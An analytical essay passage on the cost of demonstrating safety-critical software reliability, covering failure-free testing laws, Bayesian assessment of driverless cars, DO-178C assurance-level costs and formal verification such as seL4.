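This kind of selection can help most with rare cases. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* data set (2025) contains about 12 hours of driving, chosen for situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that is a share of driving time, capturing as much by random recording would take at least 40,000 hours.

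Hutter's model gives a rough estimate of how much labelling selection could save. If a fleet records everything it encounters but people label only the kinds of case that are new to the network, then with β at 0.3, a tenfold cut in error would need about 215 times as many labels instead of 2,200 times. The exponent for labelling falls from 3.3 to 2.3, but the exponent for recording stays at 3.3 because the fleet must still encounter each rare case once before anyone can label it. Selection therefore helps most where labels are expensive and recording is nearly free. Simulation could save more, but only for cases that somebody has thought to simulate.

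### What each kind of fix does to old evidence

Repairing ordinary code is risky too. Hatton, citing Adams, notes that about one correction in seven was itself faulty. But a patch usually changes only a few lines, and a reviewer can trace which other parts of the program use them. If a patch changes only how an aircraft controller handles a failed airspeed sensor, engineers have some reason to rely on earlier tests of the parts it can't affect. They can also rerun all the old tests automatically.

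Retraining can change the network's answer to almost any photograph, so the network may improve in fog but get worse at a snowy airport it used to handle well. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old network fails on 100 of 10,000 test photographs and the new one fails on 80. If 30 of those 80 failures are negative flips, retraining has removed 50 failures and introduced 30.

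The old network's record in service is then no longer enough to establish how often the new one will fail, so t in the bound may have to restart from zero. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day logs about 300,000 hours in a month. If engineers retrain the network every month, no version will have a longer record, however many years the fleet flies, and 10⁹ hours is more than 3,000 times as long.

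Engineers can limit the damage from retraining by freezing most of the network's parameters, although even a small change can affect answers far from the case that prompted it. They can also keep every past failure in a permanent test set and reject any new version that repeats one. This protects the cases in the set, but the set won't include rare cases that the old network happened to handle correctly without anyone noticing.

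## Demonstrating a failure rate by testing

Once engineers stop changing a program, they can run it under realistic conditions and count its failures. For safety-critical software, the test usually counts as a pass only if there are none. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the emergency shut-down system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, so p is 10⁻³. If the system were exactly that bad, its chance of getting through n separate demands without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). The test has to be long enough to make this chance small, say 5%:

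e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The shut-down system must therefore handle 3,000 demands in a row. The formula also works for hours or miles. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the requirement as 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

The number of trials is proportional to 1/p, so the cost exponent a is exactly 1 if every trial costs the same. The derivation doesn't depend on how the software was built, so the exponent is also 1 for a trained network.

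Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% takes 6.9/p trials instead of 3/p, a little over twice as many.

To have a good chance of passing the test, software must be much more reliable than the test can demonstrate. A system whose true failure rate F is a tenth of p still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials. For a 95% chance of passing, F must be at most about p/58, which is nearly two nines better than p.

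### A million years on one machine

Butler and Finelli considered this kind of life testing for a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The table shows how long engineers would wait, on average, for the first failure.

| Computers on test | Expected duration |
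|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli warn that a test which stops at the first failure would often lead to the wrong conclusion. Reaching 95% confidence with a failure-free test would take three times as long, or 342 years on 10,000 computers. They thought a test could rarely use more than ten, because fault-tolerant computers were very expensive.

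Simulation has made the computing affordable. If a simulated flight computer cost $100 a year to run, the whole test would cost about $340 million, a small part of the cost of developing an airliner. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower would cost $3.4 billion. But the simulator would have to be realistic enough that the conditions it left out caused less than one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, and nobody could show that by running the simulator.

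### Slow systems and fast tests

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing. The testing time falls to 1,900 years for a system that handles one input a minute, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one input a month.

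They doubted this would help much in practice. Engineers can't slow down a flight controller to make it easier to test, and slower systems usually do more work on each input, so their tests take longer too.

Testing can demonstrate very low failure probabilities for some programs that run quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated test of a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. The algorithm alone could run about a million cases a second, but most of the test time went on the test oracle, an executable formal specification. At 320 cases a second, the 4.6 million tests needed to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand at 99% confidence would take one core four hours. Showing 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would take 32 cores about five days.

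If a program has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test them all. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which gives 134 million combinations. At his testing speed, 32 cores would finish in under four hours. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, testing each combination once is enough however small p is, so the number of tests needed stops rising once p falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But adding one 16-bit sensor reading would raise the time to 27 years, and a photograph has far too many possible values to test them all.

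Ashmore accepts that real-time software is different. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour takes 4.6 million hours of testing, or about 530 years.

### The Bayesian version, and what to do after a failure

In the calculation so far, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below p, although many people read it that way. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, in which the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

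If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then to claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no more than 10⁻³, a tester needs 4,602 failure-free demands, one fewer than the classical method requires (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*).

Littlewood and Strigini used the Bayesian method to estimate how long a system is likely to keep working. With the same prior, a system that has handled n demands without failing has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of handling m more. If m equals n, this is about one half. For continuous operation, Littlewood says that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next 100 demands, a system must first handle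 9,899 without failing. As before, a claim ten times as strong takes about ten times as much testing.

If the software fails during the test, engineers have to find and remove the fault, and the regulator must then decide how long the next test should be. That decision is Littlewood and Wright's main question, which came from discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the 4,602 demands. This ignores the failure as well as the successful demands before it, so it may be less conservative than it seems. A failure on the first demand, for example, may mean that the system came from a poor team or has a needlessly complicated design.

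Their alternative counts all the demands so far and requires a larger total after each failure. The required total is 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 18,778 with nine. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the system must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing, compared with another 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602.

The scheme assumes that the repair hasn't made the program worse. Littlewood later recommended counting only the demands since the last repair, because a bad repair could do any amount of damage. A regulator could allow for both problems by requiring the longer of the two tests, which is 4,602 further demands, or more if the failure came before demand 2,033.

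### Beating a rival by a small margin

Failure-free testing can demonstrate a claimed failure rate relatively quickly when the software's true rate is much lower. If the true rate is only slightly lower, some failures are almost inevitable, and the assessor has to distinguish a small difference between the two rates from chance variation. This often happens when a new system must outperform an old one.

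Suppose the old system fails at a known rate p and the new one's rate is lower by a fraction δ. Over n trials, the new system should have npδ fewer failures than the old one would, but the count will vary randomly by about √(np(1 − δ)). For 95% confidence, the difference must be at least 1.645 times this variation, which gives:

n ≈ 2.7(1 − δ)/(δ²p)

| Improvement δ | Trials needed | Compared with 3/p |
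|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54/p | 18 times |
| 10% | 244/p | 81 times |
| 1% | 27,000/p | 8,900 times |

The required test length is still proportional to 1/p, but halving the margin roughly quadruples it. At the length the formula gives, the better system has only an even chance of passing, so a test that it would usually pass must be longer still.

The formula agrees with a well-known RAND Corporation calculation about driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, quote its results for a human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If it was only 20% safer than they are, it would need about 5 billion miles to show this.

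### When the trials don't count

The 3/p law assumes that the test inputs are representative, the oracle is reliable, the version stays the same and the trials are independent.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test, not just similar. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and stops doing its critical job while in that mode. The supplier would naturally leave such episodes out of its records, so a customer whose equipment occasionally produced that combination would see failures that did not appear in years of good records.

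Their condition is stricter than necessary. If no input is more than r times as common in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most r times the rate under test. An r of 5 therefore requires five times as many trials, but the exponent stays the same. The maintenance code is so damaging because it never appears in the records, which makes r infinite, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

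Engineers may not know all of a program's inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

An unreliable oracle can miss failures or report false ones. If it misses half of all failures at random, doubling the number of trials will make up for it. If it always misses the same kind of failure, perhaps because the people who wrote it misunderstood the requirement in the same way as the programmers, more trials won't reveal those failures. False alarms are more of a problem at low failure rates. An oracle that wrongly reports one failure in 10,000 cases would produce about 460 false alarms in a test of 4.6 million, each of which somebody would have to investigate.

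Any repair or retraining breaks the third assumption. Zhao and colleagues point out that even if updates generally improve the system, the latest one, which people will be using, may be an exception.

Trials stop being independent when they are too similar. If a simulator produces batches of 100 nearly identical landings, 3,000 landings may provide only as much evidence as 30. Trials can also affect one another through whatever the program keeps in memory. A thousand one-hour tests, each from a fresh start, reveal little about a fault that appears only after 100 hours of continuous running. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore want proof that the software returns to a known state between trials. Restarting it isn't always enough. They report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers.

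### What earlier evidence saves

The prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely also gives a 50% chance that the shut-down system fails on more than half its demands. Nobody would believe that of a system that had reached its final test. Engineers have usually reviewed and analysed such a system already, and a Bayesian calculation can take their findings into account.

But assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. If the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior near zero, which people often choose to make the mathematics easy. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a statement that assessors might be able to defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Here ε is the engineering goal, the failure rate the developers aimed for, and the 90% is the prior confidence,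 θ. Many priors fit the statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

For a failure-free test, the worst prior contains only two possible failure rates. A probability of θ must lie at or below ε, and a system at exactly ε is the least likely of these to pass. The rest, 1 − θ, goes just above p, because a system there breaks the claim but is more likely to pass by luck than anything worse. The odds that the system is the good one therefore start at θ/(1 − θ). Each failure-free trial multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is about e^(p−ε). To reach confidence c, the odds must rise to c/(1 − c), so:

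n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers, with an engineering goal a hundred times stricter. The table shows the results for c = 0.95. The miles for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 match their figures, and the middle row follows from the formula.

| Prior confidence θ | Top line of the formula | Miles without a fatality |
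|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 69 million |

The classical calculation requires 275 million miles of testing. A prior confidence of 90% cuts that by a factor of four, but a prior confidence of 50% barely reduces it.

Prior confidence reduces the required miles by the same factor at every level of reliability, provided that θ doesn't change and ε stays at a hundredth of p. Each additional nine still takes ten times as many miles, so the exponent stays at 1.

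θ may be hard to keep the same, though, because a team that is 90% confident of meeting one goal will probably be less confident of meeting one ten times stricter. If θ fell from 90% to 50%, the extra nine would take 39 times as many miles, and the exponent over that step would be about 1.6.

Prior confidence has a much larger effect in two cases. As θ approaches c, the formula's numerator approaches zero, and a team that is already 95% confident needs no test to make a 95% claim. As p approaches ε, the required number of trials rises without limit. With θ at 0.9, the test takes 1.5/p trials when p is twice ε, but 8.2/p when p is only 10% above ε, and the classical test is shorter when p is less than about a third above ε. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim below ε, because the prior statement gives no reason to believe the true value is lower than that.

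### Failures, new versions and other claims

A failure can eliminate this reduction in testing. In the driverless car example, a single fatality would raise the requirement at θ = 0.9 from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the uniform prior. This happens because the worst prior for a test with failures puts the 90% probability on an almost perfect car, with the lowest fatality rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Such a car would almost never have a fatal crash, so one crash is strong evidence for the bad alternative.

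The floor assumed for the failure rate hardly matters when there are no failures, but the result depends on it once failures occur. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of a fatality rate 20% below the human rate after 43 fatalities requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior. With a floor of 10⁻¹², their method would require about 45 billion.

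The method can also carry some evidence over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the full 69 million miles without a fatality. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full. If the developer is 99% confident of that, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. It needs more because its case rests on the comparison with the old version, without a 90% prior confidence of its own. A developer who retrains a network every month would have to justify that comparison each time.

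How far prior evidence helps also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case chance that a system will handle a given number of further demands without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has practically no faults, and it then handles n demands without failing. The formula gives at least a 97% chance that it will handle n more, whereas the uniform prior gives about 50%. For 10n more, the worst-case chance is 93%, and it never falls below 90% as long as the remaining failure rate is negligible. An operator who can accept that much risk over a system's lifetime could therefore avoid the amount of testing the 3/p law requires, but a regulator who requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour could not.

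Each claim needs its own worst-case prior. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst-case prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, to assess another gives results that are too optimistic.

Conservative methods still depend on the assumption of independent trials. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) aims to remove the assumption. Without it, however, a conservative assessor with weak prior evidence can eventually lose confidence as the failure-free record grows, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows. This can happen because a program that is slightly too unreliable may fail in long, rare clusters. A very long run of successes may fit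 such a program better than a good one whose rare failures are scattered at random.

### Where prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor look at similar earlier systems that had passed similar checks, find what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults, and lower that figure somewhat in case the data are unreliable. Successful simulation could then raise the figure.

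This would require many earlier systems, each with a long record. Even if every earlier system had met its goal, we would need 29 of them to be 95% confident that at least 90% of such systems meet theirs, and 299 to have the same confidence about at least 99%. This is the 3/p law again, applied to whole systems instead of demands. Each earlier system would also need about 27 billion miles without a fatality to show that it had met the driverless car's goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile.

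Littlewood doubts that evidence about the development process can fill the gap. He wrote in 2000 that there was surprisingly little data on how reliable the products of any particular process had been. Even good data would describe the average product, and the product being assessed might be worse than average.

The method is also most sensitive to small errors in θ where it reduces testing most. Raising θ from 0.90 to 0.94 cuts the required testing by about three-quarters, but few experts could say which figure was right. Littlewood cites research showing that physicists tend to be overconfident, and there is little reason to expect engineers to do better. An assessor could also count the same evidence twice by using the same simulator to justify θ and to run the test.

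A trained network makes the prior confidence θ harder to justify, because engineers can't trace its design back to the requirements. Zhao and colleagues would therefore base much of that confidence on a separate safety subsystem that could be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Their figure of 69 million miles depends on 90% confidence that the whole car, including that subsystem, is already a hundred times safer than a human driver.

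## Certification by assurance level: what industry pays

Regulators accept development assurance in place of three billion hours of failure-free running, which no flight controller has completed before its first delivery. For civil aircraft, the usual standard for this assurance is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA completed in 2011 and regulators recognised in 2013. It grades software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect), which has no objectives.

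### What each level adds

DO-178C has 26 objectives for level D, 62 for C, 69 for B and 71 for A. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, works out the argument that these objectives imply, one level at a time.

At level D, developers mostly check the program's external behavior. They write high-level requirements, show that these agree with the aircraft system's requirements for the software, and trace each one to its source. They then show that the finished program meets the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the aircraft's computer. They also need plans, version control and quality assurance.

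Level C covers the software's internal design, so developers must describe the architecture and write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Each layer must agree with the one above it, down to the source code, and the tests must execute every statement in the program.

At level C, programmers may check their own source code against the low-level requirements, but level B requires independence, meaning that someone else must do this check and 11 others. Level B tests must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A requires independence for still more checks, and its tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

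Suppose the controller raises the panels that reduce lift after landing only if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is idle or reverse thrust is on. Level C needs only one test, which executes the statement that raises the panels. Level B needs two tests, one for each outcome of the decision. MC/DC needs four, and testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

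IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure rates. For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, ending at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. These bands apply to a whole safety function, including its sensors and valves. For software, the standard lists techniques that go from "recommended" to "highly recommended" as the level rises. Full statement coverage becomes highly recommended at SIL 2, branch coverage at SIL 3 and MC/DC at SIL 4.

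The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) but doesn't specify failure rates. Boehm, Colbert and colleagues turned its requirements into steps for developers in *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (2004). At the lowest step above ordinary practice, developers write informal security requirements and test the product themselves. At the next, independent testers check every function. After that, independent analysts look for vulnerabilities. At higher steps, developers need a formal model of the security policy. The National Research Council counted more than 400 evaluated products other than smartcards, of which only seven had reached EAL 5 or higher.

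### What developers pay per line

The most useful prices for aviation software come from a blog post, *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018). It reproduces a chart from a report on aircraft radios that Koopman found on the website of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation. The chart covers DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, and gives the number of lines of code finished per day. The last two columns are derived from that number.

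| Level | Lines per day | Midpoint | Days per 1,000 lines at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25–64 | 44.5 | 22 |
| C | 15–40 | 27.5 | 36 |
| B | 8–20 | 14 | 71 |
| A | 3–12 | 7.5 | 133 |

*What is the Development Effort?*, a blog post by the Swiss consultancy Solcept, traces the figures to *Certification Cost Estimates for Future Communication Radio Platforms*, a report by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. Solcept says the report relies on "industry established metrics" whose source Solcept could not identify. The figures are therefore an experienced company's view of what is normal, with no list of projects behind them that anyone can inspect.

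They are at least plausible. Koopman writes that well-run teams can produce up to 16 lines a day of very solid software that no one's life depends on, a rate within the range for level B. He also notes that the report contains less pessimistic models. In one that Solcept quotes, level C costs 54% more than D, and B costs 43% more than C. At the chart's midpoints, the increases are 62% and 96%.

The spread within each level is also wide. The fastest level A team is four times as productive as the slowest, about the same as the gap between typical level C and level A teams. Nobody built the same program at each level, so differences between the programs may also affect productivity. Level A code may be harder to write per line because it performs tasks such as controlling the aircraft, or easier because designers try to keep it simple.

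Consultants' estimates of the increases are lower. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* charts what the firm calls actual cost differences between levels, which Solcept reads as increases of 35% from D to C and only 10% from C to B. The chart includes no project data, and AFuzion sells help with certification, so it has a reason to present certification as affordable. Solcept's own rule of thumb is that level C or D software costs five times as much as ordinary development, and level A or B software seven times as much. Solcept derived its estimates of hours per line of code from Koopman's figures, so they don't independently confirm those figures.

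Prices per line of code leave out some certification costs. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification at Rockwell Collins had for the first time cost more than product development. It attributes this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing integration of cockpits, neither of which has much to do with the assurance level.

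Some of the US aviation industry had complained about certification for years, so the FAA set up a programme in which NASA tried to find out which parts were worth the money. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) describes a survey that reached just over 400 people in the industry and received 300 replies. According to the National Research Council, 75% found the cost and time for MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive, while 59% said that it rarely revealed errors and 12% that it never did. The survey collected opinions about costs and did not measure spending. Hayhurst and colleagues called their findings preliminary, and they couldn't draw a random sample because no list of the relevant engineers existed.

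### Multipliers in cost models

General cost models suggest an even gentler rise. COCOMO II, described in the University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, estimates effort from a program's size and then multiplies the result by factors for the product, the team and the tools. In the 1997 version, the factor for required reliability is 0.75 if a failure would be a slight inconvenience, 1.00 if it would cause moderate losses and 1.39 if it would put lives at risk. A recalibration in 2000 narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 1.26.

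In this model, software that could kill people costs less than twice as much as software that could only inconvenience them. But the highest rating covers all software that could kill someone, so the model can't distinguish level B from level A software. Safety-critical projects also tend to score higher on other factors, such as documentation and complexity, and those factors will account for some of the cost of reliability.

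Researchers have added a similar factor for security, but their estimates vary widely. Boehm and colleagues found one earlier estimate that very secure software costs eight times as much as ordinary software, another that put the factor at 3.43, and a project that reported lower overall costs. *Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) lists five later models. Donald Reifer's factor ranges from 0.94 to 1.75. In Edward Colbert and Boehm's model, security adds between 20% and 80% at EAL 3 and between 781% and 3,125% at EAL 7.

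Both ends of Colbert and Boehm's percentage range rise by a factor of 2.5 at every level. Real projects are unlikely to be so regular, so experts seem to have chosen this factor rather than found it in project data. Boehm and Venson classify most of the five models as expert estimates and write that none has been properly validated with industry data.

Boehm and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, of a system that has a million lines of ordinary code and 10,000 lines that enforce security. The whole system costs 1% more if the security code takes twice the usual effort per line, and 6% more if it takes seven times the usual effort. Applying the strictest treatment to every line would make the system cost seven times as much. Solcept similarly advises isolating safety-critical functions so that the extra effort doesn't spread over the whole product.

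### Four nines for four times the price

In the Eurocontrol chart, the level C midpoint is 3.7 times the level A midpoint. The FAA limits major failure conditions to 10⁻⁵ per hour and catastrophic ones to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a difference of four nines. If each level's cost corresponds to its target, the cost exponent a is log₁₀(3.7)/4, or about 0.14.

For a 10,000-line program, that is the difference between about 1.7 and 6 years of one person's work. If effort rose in proportion to 1/p, as it does for testing, the level A program would take more than 16,000 years of work.

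Calculating the midpoints by averaging days per line instead of lines per day changes the exponent little, to 0.16. The exponent is 0.28 between the fastest level C team and the slowest level A team, and 0.02 between the slowest level C team and the fastest level A team.

One explanation is that level C already includes much of the cost of level A, but this doesn't explain enough. The count of objectives seems to support it, since 62 of the 71 objectives for level A also apply at C. But suppose the whole cost of level D is a fixed amount that any decent program would incur. Beyond that amount, level C takes 14 days per 1,000 lines and level A takes 111, about eight times as many, and the exponent still rises only to 0.23.

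Verification accounts for only part of the extra spending. DDC-I's *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) puts it at 60–70% of the cost of developing level A software, although DDC-I is a vendor arguing that customers can save money by reusing components with their evidence. If that share is right, non-verification work at level A takes 40–53 days per 1,000 lines, which is more than all the work at level C. Either writing requirements and designing the software also take more work at level A, or level A programs are harder to begin with.

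Another explanation is that something other than software provides the extra reliability. AFuzion claims that moving from level B to level A adds little to the software cost, because the hundredfold improvement has to come mainly from redundant hardware. But in Eurocontrol's chart, the midpoint cost nearly doubles from B to A. Redundant hardware does protect against random breakdowns, but not against design faults, which every copy of a program shares. Engineers can write two different programs for the same job, but that roughly doubles the amount of code, and a chart of lines per day wouldn't show that increase.

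A better explanation is that the FAA's limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level. Holloway and Graydon chose not to quantify the strength of DO-178C's argument, because they would have had to guess how effective each check is. So nobody knows how much more reliable level A software is than level C software, and the exponent depends on that difference.

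| If level A software fails less often than level C by a factor of | Cost exponent a |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 3.7 | 1 |

The way the checks work also keeps the price down. Reviewers read each line a fixed number of times, and testers write a fixed number of tests for each decision. This work grows with the size of the program, and each level adds a few more kinds of check. None of the objectives requires a number of trials that grows as 1/p, so the cost of meeting them need not follow the testing law. The exponent of 0.14 is for following the standard, and it applies to achieving reliability only if the extra checks remove enough faults to cut the failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

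### What the money buys

The National Research Council found very little evidence that certification makes software more dependable, and the evidence on security was discouraging. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at EAL 4. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product went on sale. Attackers kept finding ways in before and after it ended. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely threats during development and used tools that search code for errors. Critical vulnerabilities turned up at about half the rate of Windows 2000, even before the new version had been evaluated.

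The example comes from a member of the council's committee who had worked on it at Microsoft, so it isn't neutral. Still, the explanation makes sense, because Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, which an EAL 4 evaluation doesn't examine closely. At that level, evaluators mostly study documents about the product's security features.

DO-178C does cover the code itself, and avionics has a far better record. The council reported in 2007 that software had contributed to only a handful of aviation incidents and had generally not been blamed directly for a disaster. It thought avionics had done well compared with medical devices, which had no uniform software standard. Faulty software caused 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls in one study covering 1992 to 1998. Firmware problems led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators between 1990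 and 2000.

This is a loose comparison, since aircraft also have trained crews, backup systems and thorough accident investigations. Crews keep software failures out of the accident statistics. In August 2005, the pilots of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur received warnings that the aircraft was both flying too fast and about to stall. A sensor had failed, and a software flaw kept the unit that used it from rechecking the sensor after a restart. The automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet before the pilot got it under control and returned to Perth.

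Even without failures, it would take a long time to show from flight records that software meets the strictest target. If 1,000 aircraft with the same flight controller each fly ten hours a day for 20 years, they log 73 million hours. With no failures and no changes to the software, that is enough to claim a failure rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence. This bound meets the target for hazardous conditions but is 40 times the limit for catastrophic conditions. The record also can't show that the certification standard caused the low failure rate, because airlines don't fly aircraft with uncertified critical software, so there is no comparison group.

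In the most direct test, published in 2001, Andy German and Gavin Mooney compared level A and level B code from aircraft systems that had already passed certification under DO-178B. The National Research Council reports that they found no discernible difference between the two levels in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and related to safety. The council described MC/DC as the main difference between the levels and inferred that it does not much increase the chance of finding serious defects, which is consistent with the replies to NASA's survey.

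If the finding is right, developers pay nearly twice as much for level A as for level B and get software that is no better. But German and Mooney counted anomalies, and Adams's data from IBM suggest that a count of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Level A programs may also have been harder to get right, in which case matching level B would be an achievement. A surprising amount depends on this one study of software from the 1990s.

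When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, they wanted to state why the evidence for each conclusion was sufficient. Neither the standard nor its supporting document usually gives a reason, so they had to write, in effect, that meeting the objectives for level C is sufficient for level C. The objectives for structural coverage are among the few exceptions. The missing reasons don't make the standard ineffective, and many of the checks are plainly sensible. But a developer who wants to replace an expensive check with a cheaper one can't show that the replacement serves the same purpose if nobody has recorded that purpose. The National Research Council noted that developers could use alternatives to structural coverage only after considerable negotiation.

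Holloway and Graydon also found that the whole argument depends on work done outside the standard. Engineers on the aircraft side have to identify the hazards and write correct system requirements, and following DO-178C then produces evidence that the software meets them. In the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The software did what its designers had specified, so checking the code more thoroughly against its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

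## Proving programs correct, and what AI does to the price

DO-178C relies on people reading a program and testing it on selected inputs. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input, and have a computer check each step of the proof.

### A three-step proof

Suppose the aircraft controller averages two altimeter readings, a and b, each stored as a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535 feet. The programmer writes (a + b)/2. This works near the ground, but if the processor also does its arithmetic in 16 bits, the sum at 35,000 feet is 70,000, which is too large to store. It wraps round to 4,464, and the computed average is 2,232 feet.

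To prove the calculation correct, an engineer first writes a specification, for example that whenever a ≤ b, no step overflows and the result lies between a and b. The proof fails for (a + b)/2 because the sum can exceed 65,535. It works for a + (b − a)/2:

1. Because a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and 65,535, so it doesn't overflow.
2. Half the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and b − a.
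3. Adding a therefore gives a result between a and b.

The engineer writes these steps for a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Reviewers therefore don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The same three steps cover about 2.1 billion pairs of 16-bit readings with a ≤ b and more than 10³⁸ such pairs of 64-bit readings. The required failure rate p doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof costs the same whether the regulator allows one failure in 10⁴ hours or one in 10⁹, and the cost exponent a is zero.

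The remaining doubt is about the specification and the assumptions. A program that always returned *a* would also meet this specification. The proof assumes that *a* ≤ *b*, so another part of the program has to put the readings in order. It also assumes that the compiler and processor work properly. If one altimeter has failed, a correctly computed average will still give the wrong altitude.

### What seL4 cost

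The best-known proof of a large program is that of seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart) with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the work from the first proof onwards. That proof showed that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. It was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C, too much for any one member of the team to keep in mind.

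Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, new research and new tools. It thinks repeating the work would take less than 10. At the rates in the Eurocontrol chart, 8,700 lines of level A software would take 3 to 13 person-years, so a second seL4 might take about as much effort as conventional avionics software of the same size. The comparison is rough, because a proof about C code doesn't replace the plans, reviews and tests on the target computer that DO-178C also requires.

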